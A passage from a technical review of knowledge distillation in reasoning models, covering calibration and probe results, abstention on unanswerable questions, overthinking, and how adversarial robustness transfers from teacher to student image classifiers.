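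Some of the deterioration on facts comes from the way Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE, which leaves out questions that a model declined. A model that states 75% confidence in every answer and gets 7 of 100 questions right has a gap of 68 points between confidence and accuracy. If it had declined 50 of the questions it got wrong, it would be right on 7 of 50, or 14%, and the gap would be 61 points. Its ECE would be 0.07 lower even though it was no better at judging its answers. That is close to the difference of 0.08 between the instruction-tuned and distilled 32B models on SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues found that the same student states its confidence better than the instruction-tuned model on TriviaQA, and this may therefore be compatible with Zeng and colleagues' results, especially as TriviaQA is much easier.

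### The probe figures

Yao and colleagues go further and claim that distilled models lose their internal knowledge of what they are unsure about. They trained a probe on the model's activations at the last token of each TriviaQA question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. A probe that works on the starting model and fails on the student would mean that the information had gone. They report the accuracy of the probe as follows, in percent:

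| Model | Probe, comparison model | Probe, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 54.5 | 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 63.2 | 47.2 |

Nine of these ten figures match, to the decimal, the same models' TriviaQA accuracies in the first table of this section. The exception is MiMo's base model, with 53.9 here and 45.4 there. A probe tested on a random fifth of the questions would not reproduce those accuracies by coincidence, so the table most likely contains the wrong column.

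The figures can't be correct probe accuracies. The probe labels each answer "correct" or "incorrect", so a probe with 15.5% accuracy would reach 84.5% if it reversed every label. Labeling every answer "incorrect" would also give 84.5%, because MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answers only 15.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly. The claim about lost internal knowledge can't count as evidence without new figures.

There is also evidence against it for one of the distilled models, Qwen3-14B. Xi and colleagues' probe on that model was far better calibrated on TriviaQA than the model's stated confidence. At least by the time it has finished reasoning, the model has usable information about whether it will be right, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

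## Unanswerable questions and overthinking

Some questions have no answer, however much a model knows. Suppose a runner does three sprints a day, three days a week, and a model is asked how many metres she runs each week. The answer is 540 if each sprint is 60 metres, but if the sprint length is missing, the model should point this out in a sentence or two. Reasoning models often invent a length and answer anyway, which is a failure to abstain. They may also write thousands of tokens looking for an answer, which is an extreme form of overthinking.

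### Abstention before and after distillation

The R1-distilled Llama-70B is a good test of whether distillation removes a habit of declining questions, because DeepSeek started it from a model that already followed instructions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compares the two models in a benchmark of 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some depend on opinion or on events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary information, such as a question that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without giving the dog's weight.

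The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Saying "I don't know", asking for the missing information and correcting a false premise all count as abstaining. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. If a model declines 46 of 100 unanswerable questions and 2 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 0.46 and its precision is 46/48, or 0.96. Precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets, so the researchers focused on recall. The table gives averages over the datasets.

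| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-distilled Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Tülu 3 70B, before → after reinforcement | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| Tülu 3 8B, before → after reinforcement | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.53 → 0.51 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The R1-distilled Llama-70B was slightly more accurate than its starting model but declined far fewer of the questions it should have declined. Its recall on those questions was even slightly below the 0.49 of the base Llama 3.1 70B, which had no instruction training. The other distilled model, s1.1-32B, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and lost even more recall. Its makers fine-tuned it on about 1,000 hand-picked reasoning traces, which R1 wrote, according to *NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025). Kirichenko and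 colleagues report an average drop of 24% for the two models, but this figure is in percentage points. The students lost 30% and 39% of their starting models' recall.

Unlike the counts in *Thinking Out Loud*, these comparisons use the right starting models, but they don't separate the effect of imitating a teacher from the effect of learning to write long reasoning. Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, which makes it possible to measure the effect of reinforcement learning on checkable answers without R1's traces. This training lowered recall by only one or two points, but it raised average accuracy by at most one point, so it may have been too mild to change much. OpenAI's o1 went through extensive reasoning training and has the same recall as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but nobody outside OpenAI can test the model it started from.

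The content of the training data may matter more than reasoning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage of Tülu's training, sharply lowered recall on questions with missing context. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the data contained too few such questions. DeepSeek's data for its students probably had the same gap, since a problem with no answer can hardly pass a filter for correct answers.

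The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. The researchers stopped the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and made the model answer, adding "Final Answer:" for s1.1 and a similar phrase for the R1-distilled model. That wording invites an answer rather than an abstention, and the instruction-tuned models didn't get it. A small Llama model judged which responses were abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, but that check used responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which writes long reasoning.

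When the team raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose, but its recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics questions and fell on another. The reasoning traces contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. When the judge read the traces too, it counted more responses as abstentions, but precision fell. The drop was especially large for s1.1, which often writes "Wait" and criticises its own work even on questions it can answer, so doubt in a trace is a poor substitute for an abstention in the answer.

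A system prompt listing the situations in which a model should decline to answer raised abstention recall for both reasoning and ordinary models with little loss of precision. This suggests that models sometimes fail to abstain out of habit rather than because they cannot see the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues, however, doubt that a prompt can fix a model's reasoning about uncertainty.

A later study, *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result. It compared reasoning models from six families, including the R1-distilled Llama-8B, with their instruction-tuned versions. Even when the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, and this gap was larger than in the instruction-tuned models. The researchers attribute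 the gap to reasoning fine-tuning, but it can also grow when a model loses no ability to abstain, for example if it improves from 50% to 70% on answerable questions and stays at 55% on unanswerable ones. The recall figures from *AbstentionBench* don't have this problem.

### Questions with a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, measured abstention and the length of the reasoning together. They define a missing-premise problem through the set $\mathcal{F}(P,Q)$ of answers to a question $Q$ that follow from its premises $P$. The original problem has exactly one answer, and after someone removes one premise, leaving $P'$, it no longer does:

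$$|\mathcal{F}(P,Q)| = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad |\mathcal{F}(P',Q)| \neq 1$$

The team made 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?", and 300 word problems whose question belongs to a different story. They also removed a number from each of 582 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a premise from each of 58 harder problems. GPT-4o judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained. It also gives the average length in tokens of each model's responses to the GSM8K problems, first intact and then with a number missing.

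| Model | Formulas | Mismatched stories | GSM8K | Length, intact → missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 44.0 | 98.3 | 44.0 | 246 → 219 |
| s1.1-32B | 18.0 | 57.0 | 16.0 | 1,896 → 5,024 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-32B | 42.0 | 88.3 | 24.6 | 519 → 2,302 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | 84.3 | 16.5 | 1,226 → 3,246 |
| o1 | 78.0 | 99.0 | 55.7 | 348 → 838 |
| o3-mini | 76.0 | 93.0 | 23.7 | 384 → 1,516 |

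The comparison of s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is again a proper before-and-after test. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 traces cut abstention by more than half on two of these sets and by 41 points on the other. The model also went from writing slightly less when a number was missing to writing far more. (The length for intact problems is doubtful, because the paper gives exactly the same figure for another reasoning model, QwQ-32B.)

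The R1-distilled Qwen-32B abstained more often than R1 on all three sets and on the harder problems. R1's students did much worse than R1 on the invented tools, but the student's failures to abstain on these questions could come entirely from the teacher. We can't tell how much the student lost in distillation, because Fan and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned Qwen model and not the base model the student started from.

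On the formulas, the student abstained about as often as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but used 45 times as many tokens, averaging 12,911 compared with 285. R1 averaged 4,757. On GSM8K, the student wrote 4.4 times as much when a number was missing, compared with 2.6 times for R1. The student wrote less than R1 on the GSM8K problems overall, so the trait they share is a tendency to keep writing when they can't find an answer.

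Fan and colleagues report that overthinking is "contagious" through distillation, and the s1.1 result supports this. But o1 and o3-mini also wrote much more when a number was missing, so reasoning training can produce the behaviour without R1's traces. Long reasoning and failure to abstain often occur together, but not always. The two OpenAI models differ a great deal in how often they abstain, and o1 abstained on GSM8K more often than any non-reasoning model in the study.

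People don't seem to spend extra effort on unanswerable questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked volunteers whether questions were answerable and analysed responses from 83 of them. These participants took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They identified both kinds well above chance, but were better at recognising answerable mathematics questions than unanswerable ones.

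### Recognising the flaw and answering anyway

Fan and colleagues found that when a problem lacks a number needed to solve it, reasoning models often raise the possibility early that something is missing, but then keep rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' experiments, a model needed at most about the first quarter of its reasoning to identify what was missing.

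Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this mismatch in three R1-distilled students and two newer Qwen3 models. They used 1,000 problems from SUM, a set of unanswerable mathematics problems that Song and colleagues made by altering competition problems, for example by deleting or blurring information. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to write "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The R1-distilled Llama-8B abstained only 16.9% of the time. Otherwise, it either filled in the missing information and answered, or continued until it reached the 10,000-token limit.

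The researchers then interrupted the failed responses, for example wherever the model wrote "Wait", and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the responses that had never finished, the model could correctly abstain when interrupted. It could also usually explain what was wrong with the problem.

These results probably overstate how well the models recognise the flaw. If a single abstention counts as recognising it, a long response with many interruption points gives a model many chances to abstain at random. A model that randomly writes "I don't know" 5% of the time has a $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%, chance of doing so at least once in 20 interruptions. Asking for an explanation guards against this, but the researchers asked the model why the question was unanswerable, which told it that the question had no answer.

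Song and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal activations, using 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. For most of the models, the probe could tell the two kinds apart more than 80% of the time by the end of the reasoning, compared with 50% for guessing. This is stronger evidence because the probe didn't depend on a leading question. However, it may partly detect traces of how the researchers edited the problems, since they trained and tested it on the same dataset.

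Liu and colleagues used the probe to build a repair that needs no further training. It monitors the model's activations during reasoning and steers the model towards abstaining when they indicate that the problem is unanswerable. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable problems each model abstained on and its accuracy on answerable ones, before and after the repair. UMWP is a set of easier word problems.

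| Model | Abstention, SUM | Abstention, UMWP | Accuracy, answerable SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 16.9 → 60.9 | 30.7 → 54.7 | 62.0 → 60.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 21.1 → 73.9 | 47.7 → 77.3 | 69.7 → 67.3 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 37.0 → 74.3 | 49.7 → 60.3 | 70.4 → 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 → 75.3 | 80.0 → 87.3 | 60.9 → 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 → 78.2 | 82.3 → 92.7 | 66.6 → 65.0 |

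The gains are large, and accuracy falls by at most about 2.5 points. The gains are smaller on UMWP for every model, as one would expect if the probe had learned something specific to SUM. Dynasor-CoT, a simpler method designed to save tokens on answerable problems, stops a model once its intermediate answers agree. It also raised the R1-distilled Qwen-7B's abstention on SUM from 21.1% to 56.3%, although accuracy on answerable problems fell from 69.7% to 62.7%. Stopping a model earlier therefore recovers some abstentions that further reasoning would have lost.

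None of these experiments included a starting model, so they can't show whether distillation created the mismatch between recognising a flaw and acting on it. The Qwen3 models' higher abstention rates suggest that long reasoning doesn't inevitably cause this mismatch in models of this size.

### Why long reasoning can hurt a small student

Overthinking can also cost accuracy on questions that do have an answer, because errors compound over a long solution as they do over an agent's task. If each of 50 steps is right with probability $p$ and the model never corrects an error, the whole solution is right with probability

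$$P = p^{50}$$

Over 50 steps, a teacher that gets 99% of its steps right succeeds 61% of the time, while a student that gets 97% right succeeds 22% of the time. If the student writes 100 steps, its success rate falls to 5%.

Extra steps can make each step easier, so shorter reasoning is not always better, although this formula alone implies that it is. A model that solves a problem in five large steps, each right 80% of the time, succeeds 33% of the time. With 20 smaller steps at 97%, it succeeds 54% of the time. With 100 steps at 98%, it succeeds only 13% of the time, because the steps are only slightly easier and there are far more of them. *D-CoT* (Ubukata, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found this pattern in practice, with accuracy rising and then falling as the reasoning gets longer. The best length should be shorter for a student that makes more errors per step, so a trace that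 suits the teacher may be too long for the student.

Self-correction changes the arithmetic considerably. If a model catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors, each step is in effect right with probability

$$p' = p + (1-p)\,c$$

A student with 97% accuracy that repairs half its errors has an effective accuracy of $p' = 0.985$ and succeeds 47% of the time instead of 22%. If it repairs two thirds of its errors, it matches a teacher that has 99% accuracy and never corrects itself. Students learn this kind of checking from their teachers' traces, which is a good reason to train them on long reasoning.

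But checking can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders its answer, it fixes a wrong one with probability $b$ and abandons a right one with probability $a$. If $P_n$ is the chance that the answer is right after $n$ reconsiderations, then

$$P_{n+1} = (1-a)P_n + b\,(1-P_n)$$

and $P_n$ moves towards $b/(a+b)$ wherever it starts. With $b = 0.10$ and $a = 0.05$, this is 67%. On a hard problem where the first answer is right 22% of the time, ten reconsiderations raise the chance to 58%. On an easy problem where it is right 80% of the time, they lower it to 69%. The same habit can therefore help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. A student that is worse than its teacher at recognising a right answer has a larger $a$, and more of its problems fall into the harmful group.

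### Overthinking in distilled students

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of behaviour in *ReJump*. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to convert each reasoning trace into a tree of partial solutions, recording the order in which the model visited them and whether each move was a calculation, a check or a return to an earlier point. The overthinking rate is the share of solution attempts that come after the first correct one. If a model makes five attempts at a problem and the second is correct, the last three are unnecessary and the rate is 60%.

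The researchers conclude that distilled models inherit their teachers' reasoning behaviour. Their similarity measures compare the shape of the tree and the pattern of moves but not the content of the steps, so two models can score as similar even if one reasons well and the other badly. The overthinking rate also depends on ability. A student that never reaches a correct attempt can't continue past it, so a weak student can have a low overthinking rate and still waste thousands of tokens.

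Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, also tested what models do when given a correct solution partway through their reasoning. They used the R1-distilled Llama-70B and Qwen-7B, and an R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. They split each model's reasoning on AIME 2024 problems at words such as "Wait". After each piece, they inserted a full correct solution, introduced by "Alternatively," so that it looked like the model's own work, and let the model continue.

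The models often wrote thousands more tokens, questioned the solution and sometimes discarded it. On one hard problem, no model confidently reached the right answer even with the solution in its text. One model accepted the answer almost 3,000 tokens later, writing that it was short of time. A model consistently accepted the solution after a certain point in only two cases.

The paper gives examples and token counts but no overall rate of rejection. It also counts all the text after the inserted correct solution as overthinking, although some checking is sensible, because a model that accepted every inserted solution would accept wrong ones too. Inserting wrong solutions as well would have shown whether the models distinguish them from correct ones. All three models had learned from R1's traces, so the experiment can't show whether distillation causes this behaviour.

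Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, varied the teacher's reasoning while keeping its training problems fixed. They blended the weights $\theta_R$ of a reasoning model with the weights $\theta_I$ of an instruction-tuned relative that gives short answers:

$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher writes long reasoning, and at $\lambda = 1$ it answers briefly. The study used six values of $\lambda$ and three such model pairs, two of which included an R1-distilled model. The students were three instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. Each learned from the teacher's correct solutions to between 1,015 and 2,261 mathematics problems.

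Students scored below their own starting models on MATH-500 in 41 of the 54 combinations of teacher pair, student and $\lambda$. This is direct evidence that distillation can make a small model worse at the task it was trained on. Long reasoning explains only part of the decline. Students still fell below their starting models in six of nine cases (67%) at $\lambda = 1$, where the teacher wrote short answers, compared with 35 of 45 (78%) at the other settings. Accuracy rose as the teacher's solutions got shorter, but mostly because more responses finished before the length limit.

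The researchers trained each student through a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that stores everything the student learned. Adapters trained on long reasoning had between five and eight of their 16 main directions in common. If $V$ contains these common directions and $\Delta W$ is the change that the adapter makes to a layer's weights, then

$$\Delta W' = (I - VV^\top)\,\Delta W$$

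removes the part of the change that lies along them. After this edit, words such as "wait" and "recheck" fell to between 0.2% and 10% of their former frequency and the students gave short, complete solutions.

Long reasoning is fairly concentrated in these students' weights, and a developer can largely switch it off by editing them. But in many cases removing a similar amount of the weight change at random worked nearly as well, so the location is less specific than this suggests. No edit raised a student's average accuracy above that of its starting model. The students are much smaller than most of the R1-distilled models, and their training was lighter.

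Long traces seem to help larger students. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different selections of R1's traces and tested them on science and mathematics. Difficult examples, which need longer reasoning and more varied strategies, transferred R1's ability best, and adding more examples kept helping up to 500,000. Selecting long traces also selects hard questions, so the benefit may come from the questions rather than the length of the traces.

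They also tried giving the student R1's full reasoning only for hard questions, and just the final answer for the rest. They judged a question hard if R1 and Llama-3.3-70B gave different answers. Students trained on this mixture balanced accuracy and length better, and could adapt the length of their reasoning to the question. This fits the arithmetic above, in which long reasoning helps on hard problems and can hurt on easy ones.

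### Training students to reason less or abstain more

A developer can shorten the teacher's traces before distillation, but this risks removing useful exploration. Ubukata cites an earlier method that cut redundant parts of traces and lowered a student's score on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 40.0%, though the difference is only four of the 30 problems. His own method instead structures the reasoning with tags in the training text, which mark passages for collecting facts, exploring alternatives and carrying out calculations.

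Ubukata used a large Qwen3 model to write 5,079 pairs of responses on subjects such as supply chains and computer security. Each pair had one well-organised response and one with a deliberate flaw, and he trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the well-organised one. The table compares the original Qwen3-8B with the trained version that scored highest on GPQA.

| Measure on GPQA | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
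| Accuracy | 43.0% | 52.9% |
| Responses with no readable answer | 30.9% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy with a guess for missing answers | 50.8% | 54.5% |
| Average tokens | 5,875 | 2,153 |

Most of the gain in accuracy came from finishing more responses within the token limit. The third row counts each missing answer as 25% correct, the chance of guessing right among four choices. By that rule, the trained model's score should be 53.8%, not the 54.5% that Ubukata reports, so the corrected gain is about three points, or six of the 198 questions. Among responses that contained an answer, the original model was right 62% of the time and the trained one 55%, although the original model probably finished the easier questions. The method clearly saves tokens, but its advantage in accuracy might disappear with a limit above 8,196 tokens.

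Tsvilodub and colleagues designed a reinforcement learning reward, SURE, to discourage both answering unanswerable questions and overthinking. Song and colleagues had already used a reward for correct final responses to train models to abstain. SURE adds a penalty for reasoning that continues after the model has established whether any necessary information is missing. If a model writes 2,000 tokens and identifies a missing number after 500, the penalty applies to the remaining 1,500.

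Training several models of about 4 billion parameters and the R1-distilled Llama-8B improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made reasoning 44% shorter, and the models kept their ability to answer. The training questions, about 60% of which were unanswerable, came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, though the individual questions were different. A model could therefore learn what unanswerable questions in those benchmarks look like. Far fewer than 60% of users' questions are unanswerable, so it would be useful to know how often the trained models decline ordinary questions.

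Distillation itself can also teach abstention. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, use two teachers, one stronger than the student and one weaker. The student writes a response, and all three models give probabilities for the next token at each position. Training raises a token's probability if the strong teacher favours it more than the student does and the weak teacher favours it less. It lowers the probability if the order is reversed, and ignores other tokens. The loss at each position is

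$$\ell = -\sum_v m_v\, q(v)\, \tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{\pi_s(v)}{\pi_w(v)}\right)$$

where $q$ is the student's probability for token $v$, $\pi_s$ and $\pi_w$ are the strong and weak teachers' probabilities, $\tau$ is a temperature, and $m_v$ is 1 for selected tokens and 0 for the rest. Suppose the next token could begin an abstention, and the strong teacher gives it 0.6, the student 0.4 and the weak teacher 0.2. With $\tau = 1$, its weight is $\tanh(\log 3) = 0.8$, and training makes the abstention more likely.

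The researchers tested this on question answering where some questions have no answer. The figures are the percentage of correct abstentions, with all models run in a mode without long reasoning.

| Model | Qwen3 student, 1.7B | Llama-3.2 student, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 55.68 | 46.24 |
| Strong teacher | 62.32 | 69.50 |
| Weak teacher | 30.63 | 8.53 |
| Best single-teacher distillation | 69.86 | 70.58 |
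| Two-teacher distillation | 71.59 | 73.04 |

The share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose as well, from 60.14% to 72.09% for the Qwen3 student, so it wasn't just declining more questions of every kind. Most of the improvement came from ordinary on-policy distillation, and the weak teacher added only about two points. After either kind of training, the Qwen3 student abstained correctly more often than its 4-billion-parameter teacher. R1's students got worse at abstaining when they learned from fixed traces of solved problems, whereas these students got better at it when they learned on a task that includes unanswerable questions. The two set-ups also differ in the form of distillation and the use of long reasoning, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain comes from the training questions alone.

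## When robustness to altered inputs passes from teacher to student

As Wang notes, a distillation loss constrains the student only on the inputs used in training. This matters especially for robustness, which is tested on inputs the student has probably never seen. Unless the training set or the loss includes altered inputs, nothing in the objective makes the student respond to them as the teacher does.

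### Agreement at every training point

Take a teacher that sorts numbers into "high" and "low", with this logit for "high" relative to "low":

$$z_T(x) = x - 1.5$$

It answers "high" for every number above 1.5. Suppose the training inputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the student has learned

$$z_S(x) = x - 1.5 + 3\sin(2\pi x)$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so the two models agree exactly on all four inputs and the distillation loss is zero. They would also agree on any test set of whole numbers. At 2.75, however, the teacher's logit is 1.25 and the student's is −1.75, so the student answers "low". Starting from 3, an input has to move by 1.5 to change the teacher's answer, but by only about 0.08 to change the student's.

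Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, drew a similar picture with real networks on a toy problem. Each network classified every training point correctly, but the boundaries between classes differed. A student distilled from a robust teacher kept some, but not all, of the teacher's margin around the training points.

### Robust teachers and image classifiers

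Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. In an adversarial attack, a program searches for tiny changes to an image's pixels that make the network misclassify it. Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy under attack. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, raises robust accuracy but often lowers clean accuracy.

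Goldblum and colleagues distilled several teachers into MobileNetV2, a small network with about 2.3 million parameters, using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The students were trained only on clean images. The attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The table lists clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Teacher and its training | Teacher | Student |
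|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 94.75 / 0.0 | 93.53 / 0.0 |
| ResNet18, adversarial | 76.54 / 44.46 | 76.86 / 38.21 |
| WideResNet, adversarial | 84.41 / 45.75 | 92.49 / 5.46 |
| WideResNet, TRADES | 84.92 / 56.61 | 85.6 / 21.69 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises a network for giving different outputs on an image and its altered version. The adversarially trained ResNet18 passed on most of its robustness through clean images alone, but the larger and more robust WideResNets passed on much less. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet beat its teacher by 8 points on clean images. That teacher may have fitted the training images so closely that its probabilities nearly matched the correct labels, which would have made the student's training almost ordinary. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines the still-open question of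 why robust teachers fail.

Adversarially robust distillation (ARD), the method that Goldblum and colleagues proposed, puts the altered images into the loss:

$$L = \alpha t^2\,\text{KL}\big(S^t(x+\delta),\,T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S(x),y\big)$$

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|<\epsilon}\ \ell\big(S^t(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Here $S$ and $T$ are the student and teacher, $t$ is the temperature, $\ell$ is the cross-entropy with the correct label $y$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher's signal. For each image, the method searches for the alteration $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that most increases the current student's error. It then trains the student to assign the altered image the same probabilities that the teacher assigns the clean one.

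The next table compares MobileNetV2 networks on CIFAR-10. The teacher in the first two rows is the WideResNet trained with TRADES.

| MobileNetV2 trained by | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 85.6 | 21.69 |
| ARD | 82.63 | 50.42 |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50 | 46.90 |
| ARD from an ordinary ResNet18 | 84.18 | 44.61 |

Most of the robustness comes from training on altered images, not from the teacher. Adversarial training without a teacher reached 46.90% robust accuracy, and ARD reached 44.61% even with a teacher whose own robust accuracy was zero. The robust teacher added 3.5 points of robust accuracy and 2.1 points of clean accuracy over adversarial training alone. It added more robustness on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where the ARD student scored 55.47% clean and 27.64% robust, compared with 55.62% and 22.80% without a teacher. Ordinary distillation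 scored 25.54% and 1.30%.

Adding random crops and mirror images to ordinary distillation from an adversarially trained teacher also raised the student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, and its clean accuracy from 75.76% to 76.86%. Adding images altered to fool the teacher barely changed these results, giving 38.33% robust and 76.76% clean accuracy. ARD may do better because it aims each attack at the student's current weaknesses. But finding these attacks is slow, and training took 41 hours on one graphics card, compared with 5 for ordinary distillation.

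### Matching the slope as well as the value

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, tried to avoid that search. They added a term to the usual distillation loss that penalises differences between the two models' gradients with respect to the input:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(S(x),y) - \nabla_x \ell(T(x),y)\big\|_2$$

In the numerical example, the teacher's logit has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the student's has a slope of about 20 at each training point. Penalizing that difference would reveal the student's extra sensitivity without any altered inputs.

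They tested this on ImageNet, a large photo dataset, with an adversarially trained ResNet50 as the teacher and the smaller ResNet18 as the student. The last three columns show robust accuracy under attacks of different sizes, where attack size is measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 63.1 | 61.9 | 59.4 | 49.0 |
| ResNet18, no teacher | 68.7 | 24.9 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
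| Ordinary distillation | 66.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| With gradient matching | 54.2 | 48.2 | 37.5 | 9.2 |

Ordinary distillation transferred almost no robustness. Gradient matching transferred a lot of robustness to small attacks but much less to large ones, and the student's clean accuracy was 12 points lower than with ordinary distillation. A gradient describes a function only very close to a point. For example, a student with the logit $x - 1.5 - 3(1-\cos 2\pi x)$ matches the teacher's value and gradient at every whole number, but moving the input about 0.16 from 3 can change its answer.

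Shao and colleagues prove that a student trained this way is at least as robust as its teacher if the loss reaches zero and both networks behave linearly everywhere the attacker can reach. The linearity assumption rules out the cosine example. The zero-loss assumption is awkward because it requires certainty about the correct label. The gradient of the cross-entropy then vanishes whatever the slope of the logits, so there is nothing left to match.

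Gradient matching doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. In one test, the student was a vision transformer, a different type of network, that already had standard pretraining. Gradient matching raised its robust accuracy at 0.003 from 24.6% to 50.4% and left its clean accuracy almost unchanged (77.7% compared with 77.6%). Against a stronger set of attacks, robust accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 6.0% to 32.6%.

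The two studies seem to disagree about ordinary distillation. Goldblum and colleagues say it can preserve much of a teacher's robustness, and Shao and colleagues say it cannot. Much of the difference probably comes from the weight on the correct labels. Goldblum and colleagues normally gave the labels no weight, and found that robustness fell quickly when they added some:

| Weight on the teacher's signal ($\alpha$) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
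|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 76.86 | 82.93 | 91.58 | 92.14 |
| Robust accuracy | 38.21 | 28.36 | 9.65 | 2.73 |

Shao and colleagues gave the labels and the teacher equal weight. They seem to have used the same TRADES teacher and the same type of student as Goldblum and colleagues, but their students were more accurate on clean images and much less robust. With ordinary distillation, they got 92.56% clean accuracy and 5.97% robust accuracy, while Goldblum and colleagues got 85.6% and 21.69%. With ARD, they got 91.65% and 20.73%, while Goldblum and colleagues got 82.63% and 50.42%. Training on labels reinforces any cue that works on clean images, perhaps including fragile ones that the robust teacher had learned to ignore.

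Attack size also affects how the methods compare. Shao and colleagues call gradient matching comparable to ARD in robust accuracy. At 8/255, gradient matching scored 17.81% and ARD 20.73%, but at 4/255 they scored 30.16% and 49.49%. Gradient matching had 93.03% clean accuracy. Combining the two methods gave the most robust student at 8/255, with 27.50% robust and 90.67% clean accuracy.

### What students pick up unasked

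A student can gain some of its teacher's robustness to altered inputs without seeing such inputs in training. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet50 teacher on images with randomly altered colours, then distilled it into a ResNet18 using only images with their original colours. When they changed the colours of test images, the teacher's prediction stayed the same 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a ResNet18 trained without the teacher and 82.1% for the distilled one. Distillation had closed about half the gap. A control teacher trained without colour changes passed on much less of this stability, so distillation in general doesn't explain the gain.

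Students also picked up their teacher's weaknesses. Images designed to fool the ResNet50 fooled an independently trained ResNet18 44.2% of the time and distilled ones between 48% and 52% of the time. In another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independently trained students at similar rates. Distillation can also make a student less fair. In a test of gender classification from faces, a student trained without the teacher performed about equally on all racial groups. The teacher was more accurate overall but worse on one group, and a student distilled from it on the same data gained accuracy, but gained less on that group.

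Ojha and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. If the teacher computes $W_t^\top x + b_t$ and the student must reproduce its outputs on at least $m+1$ suitably independent points in $m$ dimensions, there is only one solution:

$$W_s = W_t, \qquad b_s = b_t$$

In the example with numbers, a student limited to straight lines would need only two training points to recover $x - 1.5$ exactly, because the teacher's outputs show how far each point lies from the boundary. With labels alone, the student could put the boundary anywhere between 1 and 2.

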